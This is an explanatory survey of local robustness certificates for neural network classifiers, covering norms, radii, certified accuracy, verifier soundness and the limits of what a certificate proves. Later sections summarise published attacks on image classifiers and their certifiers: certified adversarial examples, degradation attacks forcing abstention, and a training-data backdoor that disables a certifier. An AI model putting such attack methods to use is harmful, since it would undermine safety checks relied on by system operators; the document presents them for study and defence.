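# What certifying robustness in a norm ball around one input establishes

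## What a local robustness certificate is

A local robustness certificate is a proof that a neural network gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of one chosen input. For example, a certificate might cover every version of a traffic sign photograph in which each pixel changes by at most two brightness levels out of 255. If the certificate is valid, the answer stays the same whether sensor noise or a deliberate attack causes the changes. Some certificates are not full proofs and have a small, stated probability of error.

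Nobody can establish this by testing the pictures one at a time, because even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has up to about 10^548 neighbours within two brightness levels at every pixel. A certificate therefore needs mathematical reasoning that covers the whole region at once.

### Scores, margins and adversarial examples

Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier F takes a list of numbers x (for an image, the brightness of each pixel), computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores through a chain of layers. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes each layer as multiplying its input by a matrix of learned weights, adding a constant to each result and passing the results through a simple nonlinear function.

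The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score. If "stop" scores 9 and "speed limit" scores 7, the margin is 2. The prediction changes when a change to the input pushes the original class's margin below zero. A wide margin alone does not protect the prediction, because an ordinary network's scores can change steeply. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a standard network can start with a much larger margin than one built to change slowly and still lose it after a far smaller change to the input.

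Two groups reported the problem independently in 2013. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented at a conference in 2013) used gradients, the directions in which a classifier's output changes fastest, to craft inputs that evade a trained classifier. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found the same weakness in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial example" for an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong.

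They also added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits whose pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Changes computed to fool the network were about a sixteenth as large and brought accuracy to 0%. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, by changing each pixel by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓ_p Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, cite an audio example, a recording that people hear as "What is the time?" and a speech recogniser transcribes as "Cancel my meeting".

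### Four ways to measure a change

Making "slightly" precise requires a number for how much an input changes. The change from an input x to another input x′ is δ = x′ − x, and δᵢ is the change in the i-th coordinate. Four measures of the size of δ are in common use.

- L-infinity, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any one coordinate. Every pixel may move, but none by more than the limit.
- L2, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), is ordinary straight-line distance.
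- L1, ‖δ‖₁ = Σ |δᵢ|, is the total of all the changes, regardless of sign.
- L0, ‖δ‖₀ = the number of i with δᵢ ≠ 0, counts the coordinates that changed, by however much.

L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling a change leaves the count the same, but researchers treat it alongside the other three. A norm ball around x contains all the inputs within a given distance of x, called the radius. An L2 radius of 1 allows one pixel to change by all 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

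### Local and global robustness

A classifier F is locally robust at x with radius ε when

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, F(x′) = F(x).

The set of changed inputs that a certificate covers is its perturbation set, here the norm ball. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, state the same condition in terms of margins. If the smallest margin anywhere in the ball is positive, the prediction never changes within it. Their version, like Kwiatkowska and Zhang's, uses the input's true label where the formula above uses F(x), so a network cannot count as robust at an input it misclassifies. The F(x) version allows this, so a certificate based on it shows only that the prediction is stable.

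Global robustness requires stability at every input in a domain, not only around chosen ones. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives the simplest form, in which the condition above must hold for every pair of inputs no more than ε apart. No classifier that accepts all real-number inputs and predicts at least two classes can meet this condition, because it has a boundary somewhere, and two points on either side of the boundary can be arbitrarily close. Workable definitions therefore relax the condition. The one in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), for instance, disregards changes of prediction where the network's confidence is low.

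Local robustness avoids the difficulty by fixing x. Each proof therefore covers only one ball, but *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that designers would ideally like to know whether the network is robust in all the relevant balls.

### An example by hand

A linear classifier with two input features and two classes, A and B, gives a simple example. Its score for A is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and its score for B is always 0. At x = (1, 1), it predicts A with a margin of 3 + 4 − 5 = 2. A change δ to the input alters the margin by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, so the task is to find the smallest δ that reduces the margin to 0.

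| Measure | Most damaging change of size ε | Margin lost | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | lower both coordinates by ε | 3ε + 4ε = 7ε | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |
| L2 | move straight towards the boundary | √(3² + 4²) ε = 5ε | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| L1 | lower only x₂, which has the larger weight | 4ε | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| L0 | change one coordinate without limit | unlimited | no guarantee |

The numbers 7, 5 and 4 are the dual norms of the weights (3, 4). A dual norm is the most that a change of size 1 can add to or subtract from the weighted sum. L1 and L-infinity are each other's duals, and L2 is its own dual. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, prove that the distance from a point to any linear boundary is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. The two scores tie at exactly that distance, so the guarantee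 covers every smaller change.

Under L0, setting x₂ to 0 changes the margin to −2, and setting x₁ to 0 changes it to −1. Changing a single coordinate therefore flips the answer, even if the inputs must stay between 0 and 1.

So one point on one classifier has three different radii and, by the fourth measure, no protection. The largest radius does not give the strongest guarantee, because the L1 and L-infinity balls each contain changes that the other excludes. Lowering both coordinates by 0.28 stays inside the L-infinity ball of radius 2/7, but the change has L1 size 0.56, which is outside the L1 ball of radius 1/2. Lowering x₂ alone by 0.49 stays inside the L1 ball but falls outside the L-infinity ball.

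The same arithmetic shows why images are so vulnerable. With n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε can move the score by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even if each pixel changes no more than before. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this explanation of adversarial examples. They trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% when they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction.

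### Failed attacks, proofs and probabilistic guarantees

For a deep network no such formula exists, and people offer evidence of very different strength under the word "robust".

An attack searches the ball for a point where the prediction changes. Attacks are heuristic and can miss adversarial examples that exist. If the search fails, Cohen and colleagues write, one can conclude only that "a specific attack was unable to find any". The standard example is defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs and cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) then introduced three new attacks that succeeded on 100% of the images, finding adversarial examples the earlier attacks had missed. Withstanding random noise is even weaker evidence, because in many dimensions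 random changes mostly cancel out. Franceschi and colleagues show that, for a typical linear classifier with d inputs, noise has to be larger than the worst-case change by a factor of the order of √d to change the prediction, which is 28 for a 784-pixel digit.

A proof covers every point in the ball, including points that no existing attack would reach, so a better attack developed later cannot overturn it. Verification programs usually search for a counterexample. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, the property is proved when the program establishes that none can exist.

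A probabilistic guarantee lies between the two. In randomized smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues, a smoothed classifier returns the answer that the original network, the base classifier, gives most often when random noise is added to the input. Nobody can compute those frequencies exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them from samples. The guarantee's probability of error is the small chance that this estimate is misleading. Otherwise, the guarantee holds at every point in the ball. Mangal and colleagues note that entries on public leaderboards are usually expected to have a confidence of at least 99.9%.

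*PROVEN* (2018) treats the change to the input as random noise from a known distribution and bounds the chance that this noise alters the prediction. This certificate is useful for a noisy sensor, but it doesn't cover an attacker who deliberately picks the worst point.

### Sound, complete, and the certified radius

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a radius and tries to determine whether local robustness holds. It proves the property, finds a counterexample, or reaches no conclusion. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it certifies every true one, given enough time. For common networks, complete verifiers solve an NP-complete problem, so in practice their running time can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Many tools are therefore sound but not complete.

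Unsoundness is a worse flaw in a verifier than incompleteness, because an unsound verifier can issue false certificates that look the same as true ones, while an incomplete verifier only fails to certify some robust inputs.

The certified radius is the largest radius that a method could prove at an input. The true robust radius may be larger. Brau and colleagues present a widely used certificate that needs only the margin and a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast the scores can change per unit of change in the input. In L2, the certificate equals the margin divided by √2 times that constant. For the linear classifier above, the constant is 5, so the certificate is 2/(5√2) ≈ 0.28, which is valid but smaller than the true distance to the boundary, 0.40. Giving A and B scores of plus and minus half the original expression lowers the constant to 5/√2 and raises the certificate to exactly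 0.40, without changing any prediction. A small certified radius can therefore reflect the method as much as the network.

Attacks give upper bounds on the true radius. An adversarial example at distance 0.5 proves that the true radius is below 0.5, while a certificate of 0.3 proves that it is at least 0.3. With a complete verifier, one can narrow the gap between these bounds by bisection, testing one radius and then a larger or smaller one depending on the result. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports doing this for 1,000 handwritten digits to a precision of 0.001.

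### Certified accuracy

Evaluators summarize a network in one figure, certified accuracy, for a fixed norm and radius. It is the share of labelled test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at that radius. Some papers call it verified robust accuracy. If a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and a verifier certifies 60 images, of which the network classifies 55 correctly, certified accuracy is 55%. The other five certified images do not count towards it because the network's predictions on them are stable but wrong.

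On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 and 12% at radius 3, with the noise level chosen separately for each radius. A certified accuracy is therefore almost uninformative without its norm and radius. The classifier with 49% certified accuracy classified 67% of unaltered images correctly. The method could not certify the other 18% of images that the classifier got right, but some of them may well be robust.

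On a given test set, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and robustly. The share it still classifies correctly under the best available attacks is an upper bound.

### Certificates in training, before release and in use

Mangal and colleagues separate three stages at which people speak of certification, and confusion between them is easy.

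The first is training. In certified training, the developer builds a verifier's worst-case bound into the training loss, which pushes the network towards weights that are easier to certify. Kaulen and colleagues note that these networks are generally far less accurate on unaltered inputs than conventionally trained ones. Certified training does not by itself yield a certificate. SABR, one of the leading methods, computes its bounds over only part of the ball, so its training loss does not prove robustness over the whole ball, and someone still has to verify the finished network.

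Before release, the developer runs a verifier over a held-out test set and reports certified accuracy. Speed matters less here, but every input on which the verifier runs out of time counts as uncertified. Mangal and colleagues cite 2021 competition results for a small network, in which the best tools needed as much as five minutes per input to finish on up to 80% of cases. In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues still describe hard cases as often infeasible.

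In use, the system computes a certificate for each input as it arrives, and can reject an uncertified input or pass it to a person. This favours fast, incomplete methods such as the Lipschitz certificate, which takes only one ordinary run of the network. Because no true label is available, the certificate can show that the prediction is stable but not that it is correct. It still helps when an attacker has already altered the input. If the change was no larger than ε, the original lies inside the certified ball around the altered version, so the network would have given both the same answer.

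Anyone producing or judging a certificate starts with the exact claim and what it leaves out, then chooses the norm and radius. The proof comes next, by verification or smoothing. The following steps are to infer robustness at untested inputs from the certified ones and to compare the certificate with real threats, such as rotations, lighting changes and adhesive patches. The last steps are to extend the result from real-number mathematics to the program running on actual hardware and to present the case to an assessor.

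## What the certified statement says and leaves out

Local robustness means that F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in the perturbation set. This statement has a definite meaning only once four things are fixed: the function F, the centre x, the set around x, and the property of the output that must hold, which here is an unchanged prediction.

### Function, centre, set and property

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) allows the certified function F to be a single model, a chain of models, or a rule such as a majority vote over a network's predictions on randomly altered copies of the input. A certificate for the vote does not cover the network on its own, so a developer who certifies a smoothed classifier but deploys its base classifier to save time has no certificate for the deployed system.

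The centre of the norm ball is either a clean test input or, when the model is in use, a received input that an attacker may already have altered. A certificate at a clean input rules out successful attacks that start there and stay inside the ball. At a received input, whether the certificate rules out a successful attack depends on what the input was before any alteration.

The norm and radius don't fully determine the set, because most definitions admit only valid inputs, such as pixel values between 0 and 1. The set is therefore often only part of a ball. Norm balls are symmetric, meaning that if x′ is within ε of x, then x is within ε of x′. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that other sets lack this symmetry. If a spammer can only insert words into a message, the original is the received message with some words deleted, so a certificate for the received message has to cover deletions.

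The certified property concerns only which class scores highest. The scores may still change a lot, so a system that also acts on the network's confidence needs a separate guarantee for it. A valid proof also has to keep the winning score strictly ahead of the others, because at a tie the slightest change can decide the answer. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that a published certifier certified any input whose class scores were all equal, at any radius. They were able to find such inputs by gradient search on three image benchmarks.

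### Stable and wrong

The extreme case of stability without correctness is a classifier that outputs "stop" for every input. It is locally robust at every input and every radius. If a tenth of the test images show stop signs, it classifies only 10% of the images correctly, but all of them have a certificate. Certified accuracy reveals this problem, which the share of images with a certificate does not, because it counts only the 10% that are both certified and correctly classified.

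Zargarbashi and colleagues report both figures for a smoothed ImageNet classifier under L2 changes. The last column below follows from the other two.

| L2 radius | Certified | Certified and correct | Share of certified predictions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.08% | 20.0% |
| 0.25 | 64.91% | 53.61% | 17.4% |
| 0.50 | 54.65% | 47.62% | 12.9% |
| 0.75 | 45.54% | 41.12% | 9.7% |

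At the smallest radius, one in five of the smaller network's certified predictions was wrong. A larger model, a vision transformer that classifies images after a denoising step, had certificates for 78.96% of images at radius 0.25. Only 55.23% of images were both certified and correctly classified, so 30% of its certified predictions were wrong. The larger model was more stable than the smaller network, but its certified predictions were less accurate.

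A certificate can still be evidence that an answer is correct, because misclassified inputs often lie close to a decision boundary and fail the check. Franco, Lorenz and colleagues tested this filter in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*. They trained four small networks on ten classes of German traffic signs and ran GPUPoly, a sound but incomplete verifier, on 4,800 test images at many L-infinity radii. For a convolutional network with 92.7% accuracy, at a radius of about 0.003, roughly 75% of images were certified and correctly classified, while 1% were certified but misclassified. For the fully connected networks, these figures were about 50% and 2%. In the paper's summary example, requiring a small certified radius cuts errors from 8% of images to 2%, but also reduces correct answers from 90% to 80%.

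Roughly one certified prediction in 76 was wrong on the traffic signs and one in five on ImageNet. This error rate can't be determined from the certificate; measuring it requires labelled data that resemble the inputs the system will receive.

The filter also works less well on inputs that differ more from the training data. Franco and colleagues scored it by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a random correctly classified image has a larger certified radius than a random misclassified one. Random guessing would score 50%. For their adversarially trained convolutional network, the AUC was 87.7% on unaltered images, 77.2% on images rotated by up to 30 degrees and 54.4% on images rescaled by factors between 0.1 and 1. The certificates were therefore least informative on the images the network misclassified most often, since its accuracy on the same three sets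 was 90.8%, 71.9% and 38.6%.

### Inputs that belong to no class

A traffic-sign classifier will label a photograph of a frog as some traffic sign, although no such label is correct, and a verifier may certify that label as robust. Franco and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks, whose nonlinear step replaces negative numbers with zero, this is bound to happen for inputs far enough from the origin.

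Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If an input is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually enters a region and stays there. The lead of the top class then grows linearly with α, while the most that a perturbation of fixed size can reduce it stays the same. The certificate therefore holds once α is large enough, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the region and that the whole perturbation set fits inside it. The linear classifier of the previous section has an L2 radius of 0.40 at (1, 1) but 139 at (100, 100), even if all the training data lay near the origin.

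As Franco and colleagues acknowledge, real images cannot go that far because their pixel values are bounded. They therefore tested ordinary images that were not traffic signs. They took networks trained on all 43 classes of traffic signs and ran the verifier on everyday photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and house numbers (SVHN), using 1,000 images from each set. In this test, the AUC measures how often a random sign stays certified to a larger radius than a random image of something else.

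For networks trained with adversarial examples or random noise, the AUC ranged from 55.4% to 72.0%. It was surprisingly low for a network trained with outlier exposure, in which developers show the network unrelated images during training so that it learns to recognize them as foreign. That network's AUC was 18.9% on CIFAR-10, 20.1% on CIFAR-100 and 34.2% on house numbers, all well below the 50% expected from chance. At the radius where 95% of the signs still had certificates, so did 99.3% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Four standard detectors of out-of-distribution inputs scored between 97.3% and 99.9% on the same network.

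Franco and colleagues suggest that outlier exposure makes the network's output more stable on foreign images and harder to certify on real signs. Certificates did better on handwritten digits, with AUCs from 78.3% to 94.1%, and in one comparison the verifier outperformed all four detectors. GPUPoly is incomplete, so its loose bounds may account for some of the poor results on signs. Even so, a user who treats a certificate as evidence that the input is familiar can be badly misled, and Franco and colleagues recommend running a separate detector alongside the verifier.

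### Can an adversarial example have a certificate?

Whether a certified input can be an adversarial example depends on the attacker, so two published answers that seem contradictory are both right. Mangal and colleagues prove that if a system answers only when it can certify the input it receives, no input it answers is an adversarial example. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) write in *Et Tu Certifications* that adversarial examples can themselves be certified, and they built an attack that produces certified ones.

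The theorem uses the earlier argument about certificates in use. If an attacker can move an input by at most e, a certificate of radius e or more at the received input also covers the original. The theorem therefore rules out an "adversarial example", defined here as a received input whose prediction differs from the original's. The prediction can still be wrong, because a network that misclassifies the untouched sign gives the altered sign the same wrong label, with a valid certificate. Mangal and colleagues introduce the limit e only in the proof, where they assume a norm-bounded attacker, so the theorem's wording looks unconditional.

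Now suppose the attacker ignores the limit. At (1, 1) the linear classifier predicts A, and the boundary is 0.40 away in L2. An attacker who moves the input by 0.6 straight towards the boundary lands on (0.64, 0.52), where A's score is −1 and the prediction is B. The boundary is now 0.2 away, so a certificate for B with a radius just under 0.2 is valid. But the original input is 0.6 away, outside the certified ball, so the certificate gives no information about it. A system that required a certified radius of 0.6 would have given no answer.

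Two certified balls with different predictions cannot overlap, so the distance between the original and an adversarial example must be at least the sum of their radii, which is 0.4 + 0.2 in this example. Requiring a larger radius at the received input therefore forces an attacker to make a larger change. Whether real attackers are limited in this way is disputed.

An adversarial example right on the decision boundary has a certified radius of zero, which would probably prompt an inspection, so Cullen and colleagues look for examples whose radius is above zero. Their attack also uses the certificates to set the size of each step. Until the prediction changes, each step goes beyond the certified ball, since the ball contains no adversarial examples. Once the prediction has changed, the attack steps back towards the original input while staying inside the new certified ball, where every point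 gets the same wrong prediction. The attack found the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. Cullen and colleagues conclude that operators should keep certificates and class probabilities confidential. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) had already used large changes to obtain wrong predictions with what it calls "spoofed" certificates.

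A certificate cannot guarantee that an input was not manipulated. An attacker may have altered the input slightly without changing the answer, or altered it heavily and landed in another stable region. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) makes a common overstatement when it says at one point that a certificate in use can guarantee that "the input was not manipulated by an attacker". Its abstract correctly says that manipulation of a certain class could not have changed the outcome.

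### When the verifier returns no certificate

A verifier may fail to certify an input because it found a counterexample, because its bounds were too loose, or because it ran out of time or, with randomized smoothing, samples. For example, the Lipschitz bound certifies the linear classifier only up to a radius of 0.28, so it cannot certify 0.35, although the true distance is 0.40. Only a counterexample shows that the network is not robust at that input, so reporting all these outcomes as "not certified" discards useful information.

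Even a counterexample is no evidence of an attack. It proves that some point near the received input gets a different label, but the original input need not be that point, and many unaltered inputs lie near a decision boundary. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that any defence that checks local robustness at deployment is over-cautious for this reason, even with a complete verifier. Such a defence rejects some inputs that the network labels the same way as every valid input within ε.

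An attacker can make a system abstain on an input that it classifies correctly. Suppose that the system requires a certified L2 radius of 0.3 and the attacker can move inputs by at most 0.3. The original input at (1, 1) is 0.40 from the boundary, so it passes and the attacker cannot change its prediction. But if the attacker moves it 0.15 towards the boundary, the remaining distance is only 0.25, and the system abstains even though the classifier still correctly predicts A. Leino and colleagues call this a degradation attack and carried it out against leading certified defences.

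To resist both kinds of attack, the original input needs a robust radius of 2ε, here 0.6, so that every point the attacker can reach still has a clear ball of radius ε around it. Results at twice the required radius therefore show how often the system will keep answering under attack. With a required radius of 0.25, the smoothed ImageNet classifier in the table above gives correct certified answers on 53.61% of untouched images. Sampling error aside, only 47.62% of images are guaranteed to keep a correct certified answer when an attacker can move them by up to 0.25.

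Lorenz and colleagues describe a more drastic version in which the attacker can tamper with training. They planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger pattern that the attacker later adds to inputs, and aimed it at the certifier instead of the prediction. Poisoning 1% of the training data lowered the share of certified inputs by up to 95 percentage points when the trigger was present. Tests on clean data do not reveal the backdoor, because the data lacks the trigger. Existing backdoor defences did little to stop it.

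The damage from an abstention depends on what procedure takes over. A spam filter can hold messages for a person to read until the queue grows too long, but an obstacle detector in a moving car can't delay its output. Lowering the required radius reduces abstentions, but the remaining answers are then guaranteed against a smaller range of attacks.

### What a complete certificate states

Reports often leave out details that can change what a certificate is worth. One is the scale of the inputs, since a radius of 36 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255 is 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another is the kind of guarantee, since "certified at radius 0.14" could describe a proof for one image or an average over many inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the 1,950 network runs that a smoothing certificate needed in their main experiment with a single run of a test that takes little compute, which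 they calibrate on a few hundred unlabelled inputs. But the guarantee becomes an average over future inputs, and an attacker can get a changed prediction approved on at most 5% of them in expectation. The rate can be higher within a particular class, and the method doesn't guarantee anything about any single input.

The record should include the name and version of the certification tool and the arithmetic it uses, because a correct theorem does not guarantee a correct program. Tobler and colleagues took a digit classifier with no robustness training and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which left its behaviour essentially unchanged. A bug then led the published certifier to report a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. Rounding can also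 invalidate a certificate, and *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) uses this to find adversarial examples inside certified radii.

The checklist below uses the linear classifier as its example.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Exact weights, preprocessing, and whether the claim concerns the base or the smoothed classifier | Score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 for A, 0 for B; no preprocessing |
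| Centre | The exact input, and whether it is a test input or one received in use | Test input (1, 1) |
| Perturbation set | Norm, radius, input scale and limits on valid values | L2, radius 0.39, all real inputs |
| Output property | What must stay the same, and how the proof handles ties | Prediction stays A, strictly ahead of B |
| Correctness | The true label, or a statement that nobody knows it | True label A, so certified and correct |
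| Kind of guarantee | Proof, stated probability of error for this input, or average over many inputs | Proof |
| Method and tool | Name, version, settings and arithmetic | Margin divided by dual norm, exact arithmetic |
| Uncertified inputs | Separate counts of counterexamples, inconclusive results and time-outs | None; one input only |
| Attacker, for certificates in use | Largest and permitted kinds of change, and what the system does when it abstains | Not applicable to a test input |

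## Choosing the norm and the radius

A verifier can check robustness for any norm and radius, whether or not they suit the task. Researchers commonly reuse radii from earlier papers, which makes results comparable but doesn't show that the radius fits a particular application.

### The usual radii and where they came from

The table uses pixel values from 0 to 1, so 8/255 means eight brightness levels.

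| Images | L-infinity radii | L2 radii |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits, 28 by 28, grey | 0.1, 0.3 | 1.58 |
| CIFAR-10, everyday photographs, 32 by 32, colour | 2/255, 8/255 | 36/255, 0.5 |
| TinyImageNet, photographs in 200 classes, 64 by 64, colour | 1/255 | |
| ImageNet, usually cropped to 224 by 224, colour | | 0.5, 1, 2, 3 |

The choice of radius has a large effect on results. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe networks that a benchmark's proposer trained separately for each radius. On CIFAR-10, one design reached a certified accuracy of 66.04% at a radius of 2/255 and 35.49% at 8/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 83.54% when it was trained for the smaller radius and 57.19% when it was trained for the larger one.

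The only radius with an obvious technical basis is one pixel level, or 1/255, since an 8-bit image can't record a smaller change. Madry and colleagues used 0.3 for digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 in their 2017 work on training with adversarial examples, and others adopted both radii. Wong and colleagues used 0.1 for digits and 2/255 for CIFAR-10 in 2018, when provable guarantees at 8/255 were still very weak.

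Their L2 radii, 1.58 and 36/255, look like conversions of 0.1 and 2/255. Multiplying 0.1 by √(784/π), where 784 is the number of pixels in a digit, gives 1.58, and multiplying 2/255 by √(1024/π) gives 36/255. This is roughly the rule for giving the two balls equal volume, but 1,024 is the number of pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, and each pixel has three colour values. With all 3,072 values, the L2 ball of equal volume has a radius of about 54/255. The L2 radius of 0.5 is just a round number in the results of Cohen and colleagues, and corresponds to changing one colour value by about 127 levels.

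Reporting these radii makes it easier to compare methods, but some benchmark proposers choose settings for their difficulty. Ladner and colleagues report that the proposers of a power grid benchmark adjusted the size of the changes according to whether a standard attack could easily find a counterexample. For a vision transformer benchmark, the proposers used a radius of 1/255 and removed images that an attack could break or that a simple verifier could already certify. A success rate on such a benchmark measures the verifier's performance and provides little evidence of how many ordinary images are robust.

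### Converting a radius from one norm to another

For a change δ to an input of d numbers,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d ‖δ‖∞.

The left inequality is an equality when only one number changes, and the right one is when all of them change by the same amount. The largest L-infinity ball inside an L2 ball of radius r therefore has radius r/√d. For CIFAR-10, √3072 is about 55.4, so an L2 radius of 0.5 covers an L-infinity radius of 0.5/55.4 ≈ 0.0090, or 2.3 levels.

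| Images | Numbers per image | Certified L2 radius | L-infinity radius covered, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 1.58 | 14.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 36/255 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3 | 1.97 |

An L2 certificate of radius 1 on ImageNet thus covers a one-level change to any 65,025 of the 150,528 numbers in the image, because √65025/255 = 1, but not to all of them. Covering 8/255 in L-infinity would take an L2 radius of about 12.2, and the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues had only 12% certified accuracy at radius 3.

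Converting an L-infinity certificate to L2 also gives a small radius. The largest L2 ball inside an L-infinity ball of radius ε has radius ε, because an L2 change can put its whole length into a single input value. A CIFAR-10 certificate at 8/255 in L-infinity therefore covers an L2 radius of only 0.031, less than a quarter of 36/255.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the general rule as their Theorem 2. If a certificate covers radius r in the L_p norm, an attacker who measures changes in the L_q norm has potential adversarial examples beyond

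min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r.

With p = 2 and q = ∞, this gives r/√d, and with p = ∞ and q = 2, it gives r. The word "potential" is needed because the proof shows only that some points beyond this distance lie outside the certified ball, not that the prediction changes at any of them.

For the linear classifier from the earlier sections, the L2 distance from (1, 1) to the boundary is 0.40, so the theorem guarantees an L1 radius of 0.40. The true L1 distance is 0.50. No perturbation with an L1 size between 0.40 and 0.50 changes the classification, but the L2 certificate does not cover all of them. In L-infinity, the theorem guarantees a radius of 0.40/√2 ≈ 0.283, and the true distance is 0.286. The converted radius is therefore sometimes nearly exact and sometimes well below the true distance. Cullen and colleagues recommend certifying directly in the norm that fits the threat.

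### Invisible changes and sensor noise

Whether people can see a change depends on its pattern as well as its size, though many papers justify a small radius by saying that people can't see the changes inside it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 size of 19. They then added random noise of the same L2 size to the original photograph and described this change as imperceptible.

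No L2 radius can separate those two changes. A radius small enough to exclude every visible change also excludes many invisible ones, and Cullen and colleagues note that current certificates are often too small to rule out imperceptible attacks. Checking that every change within a radius is invisible can therefore show that the radius isn't too large, but not that it is large enough to cover every attack that would go unnoticed.

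Sensor noise is a better basis, because a developer can measure it by photographing a still scene repeatedly. The developer must then convert that measurement to the chosen norm. If each of the d numbers in an image has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the L2 norm of the noise is close to σ√d. For a 224 by 224 colour image, noise of one level per number (σ = 1/255) has an L2 norm of about 388/255, or 1.52, so it falls outside a certified radius of 1.

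The network may still handle random noise, because such noise usually does far less damage than the worst change of the same size. A norm-ball certificate has to cover that worst change, so a probabilistic guarantee like that of *PROVEN* is a better fit for someone who only needs protection from noise.

### When the radius is too large

If pixel values range from 0 to 1, every image is within an L-infinity distance of 0.5 from a uniform grey one. A classifier therefore can't have certificates of radius 0.5 at two images that it labels differently, because both balls would contain the grey image. Much smaller radii also cause problems. Even at radius 0.4, black pixels can rise to 0.4 and white ones can fall to 0.6, which reduces the contrast between them from 1 to 0.2.

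Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that gives the input x a different true label. If the certified radius is larger than ε*(x), the ball contains an input x₂ from another class. The certificate proves that the model gives x and x₂ the same answer, so if it is right about x, it must be wrong about x₂.

They call x₂ an invariance-based adversarial example because the model's answer stays the same when it should change. Ordinary adversarial examples are sensitivity-based, meaning that the model changes its answer when it shouldn't.

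The researchers used a program to find invariance-based examples for handwritten digits. For each digit, it searched for the closest training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used that image to alter the original within the permitted radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

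| Limit on the change | Method | Digits that people gave a new label |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | By hand | 88% |
| L0, about 26 pixels on average | Program | 55% |

Everyone who saw the unaltered digits agreed on the labels for 98 of the 100, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

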